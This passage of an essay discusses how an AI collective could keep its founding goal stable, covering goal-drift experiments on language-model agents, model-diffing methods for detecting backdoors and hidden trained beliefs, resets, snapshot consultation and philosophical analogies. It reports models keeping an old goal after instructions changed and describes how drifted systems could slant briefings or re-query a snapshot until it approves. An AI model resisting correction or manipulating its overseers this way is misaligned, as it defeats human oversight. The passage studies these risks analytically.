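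In the next test, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted, then a newer model took over for ten steps with that history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had both resisted 30 steps of direct pressure in the previous test, but here they adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting did better, though the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

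GPT-5.1 was the only model that performed well in every test. In the hardest one, GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and another ten failing to switch back properly before the new model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held.

It is unclear how general these results are, since each stock-trading experiment used only ten runs and developers have since released successors to all of these models. The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Nearly every model recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have helped,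 since it mostly involves sorting a queue.

The experiments do show that a model can resist arguments without being able to resist a bad example. In a collective of exact copies, one instance could therefore keep the goal while another with the same weights abandoned it, because they had inherited different records. Instances that leave notes for one another could spread drift in the same way.

Models' tendency to follow the record of past behaviour can also protect a goal. When Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal instead of adopting the new one. In the earlier study, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun. A long clean record might therefore serve as a second charter, and a collective would have good reason to guard it as carefully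 as the first.

These studies gave the models their goals in written instructions. A goal trained into the weights may be more stable. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but seldom drifted from those values. Violations tended to increase as the context grew. The experiments covered only three models and three pairs of values, all related to safety. If the pattern is general, a collective should train its goal into its members rather than rely on a charter in the context, provided it knows how to train in the goal it intends.

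### When exact copies compete

Some goals bring copies into conflict even when the copying is exact. "Keep the city's water safe" refers to the same water for every instance that has the goal, but "Keep me running" refers to a different instance in each case. If two instances need the same computer, sharing the second goal makes them rivals.

Much of what people want is self-regarding in this way, so copies of Stalin might fall out with one another. For simulated human minds, *AGI and lock in* suggests editing them to care more about the shared goal, or controlling them tightly. It says that designing AI systems from scratch would probably give the institution more control over what its members want. Religious orders use vows of poverty and obedience to address the same problem, but they can't edit a monk's mind.

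Whether AI systems would have self-regarding goals is unclear. Trhlik and colleagues found that choices about the model's own preservation were among the least stable across contexts, which does not look like a firm desire to survive. It is also unclear what a system would mean by "me". If an instance took the word to mean the weights, or all the instances that run from them, its copies would be allies, but if it took the word to mean only that instance, they would be competitors. Copying does not determine which meaning a system would learn, and a collective would need to find out before it filled every post with the same model.

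### A file that learning never touches

Most of these problems would disappear if an AI system kept its values in a separate file, though Hanson doubts that values are modular in this way. *AGI and lock in* considers a version in which the values are an explicit formula for scoring possible outcomes. Preserving the goal would then be a storage problem, which error correction already solves. The collective could let its members learn anything, with little need for the resets and supervisors that the paper otherwise proposes.

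Current models have no separate values file. The same weights hold their facts, habits and goals, mixed in ways that researchers only partly understand. The nearest equivalent is probably the system prompt, but in the stock-trading experiments, keeping an exact copy of the goal in the system prompt throughout did not prevent drift. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a system prompt competes with everything else in the context, whereas the values file would by definition control what the system does.

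Even a perfectly copied values file has to refer to the world. To apply the instruction "keep the water safe", a system needs a concept of safe water, which it stores in the part that learns. If that concept changes as the system learns more chemistry, its conduct will change too, even though the file stays exactly the same. *AGI and lock in* describes goals that depend on shifting concepts as an especially difficult case.

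A designer could also put the concept into the separate file, with many examples and exceptions and some rules for weighing them. But the more the file contains, the more it resembles a frozen interpreter, which depends on the rest of the system for descriptions of what is happening. The rest of the system keeps learning, so its descriptions can change, and the interpreter's judgments can change with them. The separate file would still be a real improvement, because learning could no longer rewrite the goal directly.

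### Bits and behaviour

Error correction protects a system's stored bits but does not stop its behaviour from changing. *AGI and lock in* itself raises the danger that learning could shift a system's values. Error correction would not repair such a shift, because no bit has flipped by accident. Decisions are also harder to check than bits, because a stored bit should match its earlier value, while a new decision has no earlier answer to compare it with.

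In reply, the paper proposes using redundancy again when the institution restarts its original interpreter for an important decision. The institution would start several copies, give each a different summary of the case with the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss the case or vote. It could then test for errors without a stored answer. If the verdict depends on the order of the evidence, and the copies agree that the order shouldn't matter, something has gone wrong.

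Majority voting helps less here than it did for disks, because each instance is far more likely to err than a disk. Suppose a misleading context leads each instance to the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is then wrong about 2.8% of the time, and a majority of nine about 0.09%, which is a useful improvement but nowhere near the three in a trillion for disks. If each instance is wrong 60% of the time, voting makes things worse, and a majority of nine is wrong about 73% of the time. A panel of Qwen3-235B instances that had all read GPT-4o mini's trading record would probably have voted to continue drifting. Copies with the same weights are also liable to make the same mistakes, so the assumption of independence is doubtful.

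A better version of the reply is to keep the bad record away from the interpreter. The newer models hardly drifted when they began with a clean context, so restarting from one would probably have cured most of their inherited drift. People have no comparable remedy, since a bishop's memory of the last thirty years can't be erased. Restarting works only while the weights stay fixed, because a collective that keeps training its members changes what it is copying. It also discards whatever could be learned from the old record. A fresh instance in charge of the fund would still find the wrong stocks in its portfolio, and it would need an account of how they got there from a source it had reason to trust.

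## Saved snapshots as a standard of comparison

Churches and states still have their founders' writings but can no longer consult the founders. When Americans argue about whether the police may track someone through a phone, they can read the ban on unreasonable searches that James Madison helped to draft, but they can't ask him whether it covers phone tracking. A collective that stored a snapshot of its founding model would have the founding texts and could also put new questions to something close to the founder's mind.

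An AI collective could compare its current members with a saved snapshot to detect change, and reset them to the snapshot to undo any change since. It could also run the snapshot and consult it on a question that nobody had foreseen.

### Detecting change

The simplest comparison checks whether two files of weights are identical to the last bit. This is quick and is a good way to find damage or tampering. But any further training changes the weights, so the check flags a model that has learned about a new type of water pump as well as one whose goals no longer include water. It also misses drift that leaves the weights unchanged, as happened with the models that took over GPT-4o mini's trading record.

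A comparison therefore has to identify which differences matter. Programmers have an easier version of this problem. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains that they use a "diff" program to find the 50 lines that have changed in a million, and then read those lines. Nobody can read a model's changed weights this way, so researchers have developed model diffing, a family of methods they use to look for differences between two models and try to describe them in words.

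One approach is to give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this with 1,000 prompts from real users. In one test, a model had received extra training on risky financial advice. The comparison revealed that it gave harmful advice, even though it did so in only 3.4% of a fresh set of cases, and that its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite revealed an undocumented increase in the share of answers containing tables, from 0.7% in the older version to 13.9% in the newer one.

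The method failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, a real side effect of the training, but they did not find the assumption because the model never expressed it in response to those prompts.

A fixed set of prompts can miss rare behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to the two models being compared and follows up on anything odd. It raised few false alarms when the models were identical. The researchers also planted behaviours, such as replying in French to any prompt under 30 words, and the agent was generally better at finding the behaviours than their triggers. That would be a problem for a collective, which needs to know both that a member sometimes departs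 from the goal and when it will do so.

The agent also missed the assumption about the user's gender. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model's training, which had changed so many other things that the assumption didn't stand out. That explanation isn't very reassuring, because the members of a working collective would also have changed in many other ways.

Other methods examine more than a model's answers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) ran ordinary text through a model from before and after extra training, and compared the scores that each version gave to every possible next token. Tokens whose scores have risen are clues to what the extra training was about. The test model had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the AI systems that grade answers, such as that they prefer recipes with chocolate even when chocolate is inappropriate, and then trained to hide these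 beliefs. The method found tokens related to at least a third of them. Which beliefs it found depended partly on the text. With Spanish or multilingual text, for example, it found colour words that pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. But a token is only a clue, since "chocolate" could also mean that the model had been trained on a lot of cookery books.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a similar method that compares the models' internal activity. An AI investigator with access to the results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. But the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. The members of a collective would probably learn from a similarly broad mixture of experience, so their changes may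 be harder to identify this way.

Comparing a model with a saved snapshot can also easily make a harmless change look dangerous. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several methods on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The best method translates differences in the weights into words, and in 11 of 12 settings it ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten. No single method caught everything. The researchers also trained harmless control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and two results that had looked like detections appeared in the controls as well. In those cases the methods had detected the extra training rather than the backdoor, which is a subtler form of the file comparison's weakness.

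All these comparisons are between models of the same or similar design. A collective that had moved to a successor with a different design would need something like the tool in Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). The tool sorts features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) into those that two models share and those that only one of them has. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. In a simulation with known answers, the tool found more of the real differences than older tools did, but it usually raised more false alarms too.

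Anthropic suggests that this kind of comparison might have caught the flattery in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also warns that one comparison can flag thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter. At the time of the announcement, the researchers had not yet tried the tool on frontier models.

A collective would therefore have a much better way of noticing change than any church has had, since nobody can compare today's bishops with the apostles. But a comparison that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a related point, that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent. In most of these studies, the researchers had also planted the change, so they knew what to look for.

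### Restoring an earlier state

A collective that can't tell whether its members have drifted could reset them anyway. Suppose it has a thousand members, each with a 0.1% chance of drifting on any given day, and that a member that drifts stays that way until it is reset. After a year without resets, about 306 members would have drifted (1,000 × (1 − 0.999^365)). If the collective reset every member each night, only about one would have drifted by the end of a typical day.

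With daily resets, a given system still has a 31% chance of drifting at least once during the year, but the drift ends the same night. On average, a system without resets spends 59 days of its first year in a drifted state, while one with daily resets spends about a third of a day. Resets therefore help a great deal if a drifted system does its damage slowly, but much less if it can do something irreversible in an afternoon, such as deleting the snapshot.

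Each reset also erases whatever the system has learned since the last one. An engineer who forgot everything overnight would never finish a bridge, and *AGI and lock in* accepts that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with competent work. One compromise is to reset less often. With monthly resets, the chance that a system has drifted by the end of the month is about 3%, thirty times the daily figure, and the system still never has more than a month's experience.

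For research and engineering, the paper suggests finding the smallest change that would give a trusted system a particular skill, then testing the changed system thoroughly. Copies that had spent much less time on the problem would have to approve every new insight or design. The collective could then reset its engineers to the skilled version instead of the original, so they would have much less to relearn. But each new skill moves the starting point a little further from the founding model, and the tests used to approve it may miss the same things as model diffing.

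The 31% calculation also assumes that drift happens by chance, so that a fresh copy in the same position would probably be fine. But sometimes the same input causes the same change every time. Suppose the systems that guard a city's water read a daily report on residents' complaints, and reading it always leads them to treat a lack of complaints as proof that the water is safe. A reset at midnight restores the original goal, but the next morning's report changes it again. The daily chance of drift is then 100%, however often the collective resets its members.

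*AGI and lock in* proposes a different remedy for each kind of drift. Votes among many systems with slightly different backgrounds could remove random drift. For systematic drift, the institution would find the cause and change the system's design. If that failed, it could build weak AI systems to recognise the input that causes the drift and keep it away from the other systems.

Such a filter works only after someone has noticed the problem, and if every member changes in the same way, there may be nobody left to notice except the snapshot. The filter may also block something important, since complaints could be the first sign of a burst pipe. (If every fresh copy draws the same conclusion from the same true facts, the founders might not call it drift at all.)

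### Consulting the original

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares reloading an original AI to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Snapshots of the American founders' minds would not always agree. Madison and Hamilton wrote most of *The Federalist*, a series of essays supporting the new Constitution, in 1787 and 1788. In December 1790 Hamilton proposed a national bank, and in February 1791 Madison argued in Congress that the Constitution gave it no power to create one. Both men were alive and could explain what they thought, so the loss of the founders' minds did not cause this dispute. That loss may have caused many later disputes, but a snapshot would remove only part of the reason that people disagree about a founding text. A collective with a single founding model would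 at least have only one founder's snapshot to consult.

Someone would still have to tell Madison's ghost what had happened since he died. He would need to know what a phone is before he could say whether tracking one counts as a search. A briefing could describe the phone's location data as business records that customers share with a telephone company, or as a log of where a person has slept, worshipped and seen a doctor. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would probably lead to different rulings. *AGI and lock in* acknowledges that the facts a freshly started judge needs for its judgment could still sway it, even though it has had no chance to drift through irrelevant experience.

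The order in which an AI model sees the facts can change its decision. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) asked seven models to rule on 98 proposed actions and presented the same evidence in different orders. Six of the models changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of the actions. The seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%.

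Wording may matter more than order. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that, in Google's Gemma 4, the framing of a source had roughly four times as much influence as its position. Format matters too. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge that received its evidence as a graph written as text caught 97.9% of what it should have caught, but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as when it read the full source. A later correction may not undo a slanted briefing. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) suggests that AI models playing jurors, like many human jurors, don't easily change their minds once they have heard the background to a case.

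A snapshot stored for decades would have a lot to read, and reading can change a model's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about political issues before and after they read long texts. Grok 4's stated beliefs shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read the texts, and in 10.8% after it did its own research. The actions it chose shifted about equally often, in 23.3% of cases after reading and 24.7% after research, so letting a snapshot find its own facts might not make its actions any more stable.

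The most worrying possibility is that the systems under suspicion brief the snapshot. The snapshot has no information about the years since it was saved, so it has to rely on systems that were running during those years, which may have drifted. They could mislead it without lying, because instances that had come to treat a lack of complaints from residents as proof of safe water would sincerely consider the complaint figures the main fact to report and the hospital figures a detail.

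They could also keep asking the snapshot until they got the answer they wanted. Unlike a human judge, it wouldn't remember hearing the same question yesterday. If it would approve a plan after 10% of plausible briefings, someone who tried 20 independent ones would have an 88% chance of getting at least one approval to show to the others. As a partial defence, Bounite and Iklassov suggest letting a random procedure, chosen in advance, determine the order of the evidence. A collective could also keep a public log of every consultation, including those with unwelcome answers.

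### Testing the remedy of several copies

As a remedy, *AGI and lock in* proposes briefing several copies of the original in different ways and having them advise on how to brief further copies.

This works quite well against order effects. Bounite and Iklassov presented each case in three orders and accepted a decision only if it was the same in all three. Contradictory decisions fell from 3–47% of cases, depending on the model, to 0–2%, but the models then gave no decision in 5–65% of cases. A collective would consult its founding model mainly about hard questions, which are probably the ones where the copies would most often disagree.

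Missing facts are a different problem. Suppose five copies of a system each write a briefing, and each has an independent 20% chance of leaving out a crucial fact. If the copies vote, and any copy without the fact votes the wrong way, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they share their briefings first, they are wrong only when all five briefings lack the fact, about 0.03% of the time.

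Sharing facts is therefore much better than voting, but discussion can also change the copies' beliefs without adding any facts. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model. A collective could reduce this risk by asking the first five copies only to list the facts, then having fresh copies decide from the combined list.

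Even this fails if all the briefings draw on the same incomplete records. If drifted members control the records and have left out the hospital figures, none of the five copies will see them, and their unanimous verdict will look like strong confirmation. The briefings need to draw on independent sources, such as original logs that no member can edit. Someone with a motive to find what the others left out would also help. Human courts have opposing lawyers for this, but a collective of copies with a shared goal would have to create the opposition deliberately.

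### Which snapshot is the original?

Detection, restoration and consultation all require deciding which snapshot counts as the original. Developers save many versions of a model during training. The founders might choose the version that first met their tests, a later one that had discussed hundreds of borderline cases with them, or one that had done the job for a year and understood it better. These versions could disagree about a new case.

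Madison would have given different answers at different times. In 1816, as president, he signed the law that created a second national bank. He had concluded that long acceptance of the first bank had settled the constitutional question. Someone with snapshots of him from 1791 and 1816 could have chosen the one that gave the ruling they wanted.

Religions made a similar choice when they fixed a canon, the list of writings that count as scripture. Early Christians read many gospels and letters that are not in the New Testament. The earliest surviving list of exactly its 27 books is in a letter that Athanasius, bishop of Alexandria, wrote in 367, more than two centuries after most of the books' authors had died. Church leaders chose books partly by whether they agreed with the faith the leaders already taught. Later generations used the canon to judge the church's teaching. Churches also settled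 on different lists. The Ethiopian Orthodox Church includes the Book of Enoch, which most others leave out, and Catholics and Protestants still disagree about several books of the Old Testament.

A collective that chose its reference snapshot late could run into the same circularity. Members that had already drifted would tend to prefer a snapshot whose goals matched their own, and comparisons with it would then show little or no drift.

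The founders could avoid this by choosing a snapshot at the start and publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, so that nobody could secretly replace it. But they would be choosing before they knew the model's faults. If a flaw were discovered ten years later, it would already be part of the standard, and any member that had overcome it would appear to have drifted. Replacing the standard with a newer snapshot every year would allow corrections, but it would recreate the chain of teachers, in which small changes can add up without limit.

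A split over which snapshot to use could be harder to heal than a split over a text. Rome and the Society of St. Pius X appeal to the same founders and argue about what those founders meant. If two factions of an AI collective had different snapshots, each could restart its own founder, describe the dispute fairly, and receive that founder's sincere support.

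## Applying an unchanged goal to a changed world

Error correction and snapshots can protect a goal from damage, but they don't determine what the goal requires in a case its founders never imagined. Much of the change in human doctrine has come from such cases. For example, Jewish scribes copied the Sabbath laws almost perfectly, but their readers still disagreed about how those laws applied to lamps.

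Suppose the founders of a collective give it the goal of protecting persons. In their world, every person has one body and one mind, and the number of persons changes only through births and deaths. Decades later, the systems learn to copy a human mind and run the copy on a computer, and to merge two minds into one that remembers both lives. Is it killing to delete a minute-old copy of Ann? If Ann and Ben merge, have two persons died, or one, or none? The collective has to answer these questions even though the founders' words, weights and snapshots are all intact.

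### Newman's tests

Churches have had this problem since they began to teach things the first Christians never put into words. Protestants called many later Catholic doctrines, such as purgatory, corruptions of the original faith. John Henry Newman, an English clergyman about to become a Roman Catholic, answered them in 1845 with *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*.

In his opening chapter, *On the Development of Ideas*, Newman argues that a living idea has to change "in order to remain the same", because people attack it, defend it and apply it in circumstances that its first holders never met. Ker (2001), in *Newman, the Councils, and Vatican II*, stresses that Newman does not mean change for its own sake. Newman also rejects the saying that a stream is clearest near its spring. He thinks a young belief is still mixed up with the accidents of its time, and nobody yet knows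 its worth. A collective that treats its earliest snapshot as the best authority on its goal is assuming that Newman was wrong about this.

If ideas have to change, people need a way to tell growth from decay. In *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*, Newman proposes seven marks of a genuine development:

- It keeps the same type, as an adult animal keeps the basic form it was born with.
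- It keeps the same principles. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, left the offices of the republic in place and took most of them himself, so the forms outlived the principle behind them.
- It can absorb outside ideas without breaking up.
- It follows logically from what came before, even if nobody reasoned it out at the time.
- Early hints anticipate it. The first monks mostly did manual work, but Pachomius, who wrote the first monastic rule, required a library in every house, so the scholarly monks of later centuries had a precedent.
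- It adds to earlier teaching and protects it, without reversing it.
- It lasts, because corruption is usually quick.

A collective with a rule that protects persons could make either of two rulings about duplicates. Under the first, Ann's duplicate is Ann, so she survives as long as either of them does. Under the second, the duplicate is a new person with the same protection as anyone else. Both rulings keep the rule's general type, and neither reverses an earlier decision. Each also has an early hint in its favor, since the founders presumably counted a patient who woke from a coma as the same person as before, and identical twins as two persons. We could use Newman's marks to detect that a collective had begun to sell its protection to the highest bidder, but not to choose between these two rulings.

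Two of the marks, long duration and logical sequence, work especially badly as tests of drift. A dominant AI institution could keep a corrupt goal going for a million years, so its lasting a long time is no evidence of health. As for logical sequence, Newman thought that German Lutherans had moved by orderly steps from Luther's creed to open unbelief, and he called the outcome a faithful development of the original idea. Luther would have been horrified, so a change can be faithful by Newman's measure and still be drift.

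People who knew the same history also reached very different verdicts on it. According to Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption*, the historian Edward Gibbon and Newman's brother Francis regarded the whole Catholic system as one corruption after another. The theologians Edward Pusey and Ignaz von Döllinger accepted nearly all of it and thought serious corruption began only in the nineteenth century. CBCEW's *Development of Doctrine*, a short account from the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, concedes that none of the seven marks is conclusive. Newman himself, in *On the Antecedent Argument in behalf of Developments in Christian Doctrine*, calls such tests "instruments rather than warrants of right decisions" and thinks them better at answering objections to a decision than at proving it correct.

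### Fixed and living meanings

American lawyers have a similar argument about their Constitution. Originalists hold that a clause's meaning was fixed when the country adopted it, and that judges should apply that meaning to new facts. Supporters of a living constitution hold that what a clause requires can develop as society does.

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. Women were persons in 1868, but few people expected the amendment to change much for them. In 1873 the Supreme Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a law licence because she was a woman. In 1971, with the wording of the equal protection clause unchanged, the Court used it for the first time to strike down a law that discriminated by sex. That case, *Reed v. Reed*, concerned an Idaho rule that preferred men to women as administrators of a dead person's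 estate.

On a living reading, Americans had come to understand equality better. Originalists disagree among themselves about the case. Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known of them, said in an interview published in 2011 that the Constitution does not prohibit sex discrimination. The same year, the law professor Steven Calabresi and his co-author Julia Rickert argued on originalist grounds that it does. The dispute is over what became fixed in 1868. If that includes the applications people expected then, laws like Idaho's are constitutional. If it is only the general rule against treating some citizens as a lower class, the people of 1868 misapplied their own rule.

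Originalism allows new applications. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), Scalia wrote the Supreme Court's opinion that police had searched a house when they pointed a heat-sensing camera at it from the street. Such cameras didn't exist in 1791, when the states ratified the ban on unreasonable searches, but Scalia reasoned that the ban should preserve the degree of privacy people had then.

A collective trying to be strictly originalist about "persons" would face the same choice. It could keep the founders' list of who counted, which doesn't include duplicates like Ann's, or it could keep their reason for protecting anyone on the list. Either would keep the goal exactly as it was, but the two could lead to opposite rulings on whether to delete Ann's duplicate.

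### When the model of the world changes

The founders' difficulty with duplicates has a more general form. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, which he calls its ontology. If the agent replaces this model with a better one, the new model may not contain those things. He calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

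De Blanc's proposed repair has four steps:

1. The agent begins with an old model, O₀, and a utility function U, which gives each possible state of O₀ a score.
2. It finds that a new model, O₁, fits the evidence better. U gives no scores to the states of O₁.
3. It builds a translation, φ, which matches each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each.
4. It scores each new state by the average score of the matching old states, weighted by those probabilities: U₁(s) = Σ φ(o|s) × U(o), where s is a new state and the sum runs over every old state o.

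The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on how the two models behave, not on the names of their states. He therefore looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about the agent's actions and observations as accurately as possible.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end therefore keeps its score of 1, and every other position scores 0, as most people would expect.

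The example works because the goal refers to a place that exists in both models. Suppose the agent's goal had instead been to stand in the second position from the left. With the same translation, the second position in the new corridor would score 1 and the middle one would score 0.503. The agent would then give about half the full value to a place its designers had never thought about, because of how the search happened to divide it.

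Duplicated and merged minds are more like the middle of the corridor than the end. The founders' model contains persons who are alive or dead, and a simple version of their goal gives one point for each person alive. The new model contains running minds, and at least two translations are available:

| Situation | Ann lives on in any mind that continues hers | Every running mind is one person |
|---|---|---|
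| Ann alone, never duplicated | 1 | 1 |
| Ann and Ben, separate | 2 | 2 |
| Ann and her duplicate | 1 | 2 |
| Ann and Ben, merged | 2 | 1 |

The translations agree in every situation the founders knew, so the founders' past decisions can't show which one is right. Under the first translation, the collective could delete a duplicate without loss, even one that had spent ten years building a life of its own. Under the second, it would have to forbid Ann and Ben to merge, even if both wanted to. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that someone who divides in two survives as neither of the resulting people but loses nothing that matters. If he is right, the number of survivors may be the wrong thing to base the goal on.

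A method like de Blanc's would probably favour the second translation, because two running duplicates behave much like a pair of twins. But it would choose the translation that predicts better, and predictive accuracy is weak evidence of what the founders cared about. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, defined only for a certain class of models and too slow for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's possible actions stay the same, whereas a collective that has learned to duplicate minds has gained a new action.

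He also considers avoiding the crisis altogether by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, since those do not change with its theories. He finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. For example, a collective whose goal is to keep the number of deaths shown on a dashboard at zero could break the dashboard instead of preventing deaths.

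Most of a collective's goal would probably survive most discoveries. Thermostats still work even though physicists gave up the classical atom, and the new theory explains why the old measurements were nearly right. Problems arise when a discovery separates things that had always occurred together.

This has already happened with death. Until the 1950s, a person's heartbeat and brain function always stopped within minutes of each other, so nobody needed to decide which one defined death. Ventilators then kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed treating such patients as dead, and most legal systems later agreed, though their rules differed. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain standard. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious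 objection to that standard, and she was legally alive there until 2018.

People also go through crises of this kind on a larger scale. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, finds that many former aims no longer make sense, and has to rebuild them. Many such people start from the same creed, but they don't all end up with the same values.

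A model trained on human writing has no explicit table of scores. Its concept of a person is about as rich and vague as ours, and it would immediately give some answer about duplicates. An ontological crisis in such a system would therefore look more like a court ruling on a hard case than a breakdown, which makes it easier to overlook.

### Three signs of drift

In *AGI and lock in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose three signs for telling whether a system that has learned new facts has drifted or simply responded to them.

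One sign is that the system aims to do something that contradicts a statement by the original version, where the statement is so clear that any sensible listener would see the conflict. This test would catch a collective that began to kill ordinary people for their property. It helps little with the deletion of Ann's duplicate, because we can't tell whether a rule against killing persons forbids the deletion unless we already know whether the duplicate is a person. The test can also wrongly flag a faithful application. For example, founders who wanted to protect persons might have written that nobody may ever stop a person's heart. Surgeons now routinely do so during bypass operations, and the founders would surely have approved if someone had explained why.

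Another sign is that a less-informed version of the system, given a short and accurate summary, is confident that the informed version has broken a rule it never wanted broken. A saved snapshot of the system can be used for this check, which catches gradual change. Suppose the collective at first lets people delete duplicates up to a minute old, and doubles the limit every year. After twenty years, the limit is about two years. Each year's systems see only a doubling of the limit they are used to, but the original would see that the collective now deletes people who have lived apart for two years.

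The result of briefing any snapshot, though, depends on the wording. Suppose a million people duplicate themselves each morning, do two jobs and merge again at night. One could tell the snapshot that the collective ends a million minds every evening to save electricity, or that a million people remember two working days instead of one. The paper suggests having some limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the snapshot object. They would find many, because almost any complicated practice, including bypass surgery, sounds terrible in some accurate description.

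Shock is in any case a poor guide to whether a new application is faithful to the original goal. Newman gives the example of Saint Peter, who had a vision commanding him to eat animals that Jewish law forbade. The command horrified him, though Newman thought it was already implicit in the faith Peter taught. The same problem arises outside theology, since many founders in 1868 would have been shocked by women judges.

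The remaining sign of drift is that a system's judgment depends on something it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. An interpreter that first hears about a duplicate with ten years of its own memories may decide that all duplicates are persons. If it first hears about a copy that ran for a second, it may decide that none are. But a newly restored founder might be just as inconsistent, even though it has had no time to drift. The inconsistency shows that the goal has not settled the question, and the paper allows that new information may bring ambiguity rather than drift.

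These signs would still be useful warnings, and no church has any as good. They work best for obvious departures. A calm, consistent ruling on duplicates might not trigger any of the three, even if the founders would have hated it had they understood it.

### Reasoning about the goal itself

New facts are not the only source of change, because a system can also revise its goal by thinking about it. Suppose one of the systems that protect persons reasons as follows:

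1. The founders wanted to protect persons.
2. They valued persons for their experiences, memories and plans.
3. A merged mind keeps all of these.
4. One merged mind is much easier to protect than billions of separate ones.
5. The collective should therefore merge everybody.

No step looks like a decision to abandon the goal. The most likely mistake is in step 2, which replaces the goal with a plausible reason for it and leaves out other things the founders may have cared about, such as people's separateness and their consent. But the Supreme Court used similar reasoning from a rule to its purpose when it came to protect women in 1971, and Scalia did the same in dealing with heat-sensing cameras. If a collective forbade its members to ask what the goal was for, it would prevent the bad arguments but also lose its best method of deciding new cases.

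Human doctrines change this way too. Newman describes an idea growing in someone's mind just by remaining there, as one aspect leads to another without the person noticing. The logical arguments often come afterwards, when the person has to defend the result. Storing a goal exactly does not prevent this. Geng and colleagues found that debate alone often shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs, which suggests that AI models are open to something similar, although the experiments were not about a model's own goal.

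A system that foresaw the danger might lock in its interpretation before encountering another argument. But checking that the interpretation was the right one would require more of the reasoning the system was trying to avoid.

*AGI and lock in* points out that its methods for preventing drift would also prevent changes that come from reflection, which many people would want. It raises a further possibility that would limit its conclusion, that there are moral truths careful thinkers tend to discover. If so, institutions that kept thinking might converge on much the same behaviour from very different starting points, and only those that refused to pursue some questions could keep an arbitrary goal.

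### Stopping the world

An institution could, however, refuse to work out how its goal applies to new cases. Finnveden and colleagues observe that even incoherent values could stay stable if their holders prevented philosophical progress. The institution could adopt a safe but second-best answer to any dilemma that reliably divides its systems. If it also halted technological and social change, new cases would become rare.

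According to the paper, purely technological progress is unlikely to change an institution's values. The duplicates suggest that this is too optimistic. Once someone builds the machine, the collective faces the question of whether Ann's duplicate is a person, even if nobody has published any philosophy.

A halt would therefore have to include technology, which would harm the persons the collective exists to protect. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could postpone. If the collective froze medicine to keep its concept of a person clear, some people would die earlier than they otherwise would have. It could ban only the research that leads to duplication, but some of that research, such as brain scanning, also helps surgeons treat epilepsy. The collective would also have to predict which discoveries would cause trouble before anyone had made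 them.

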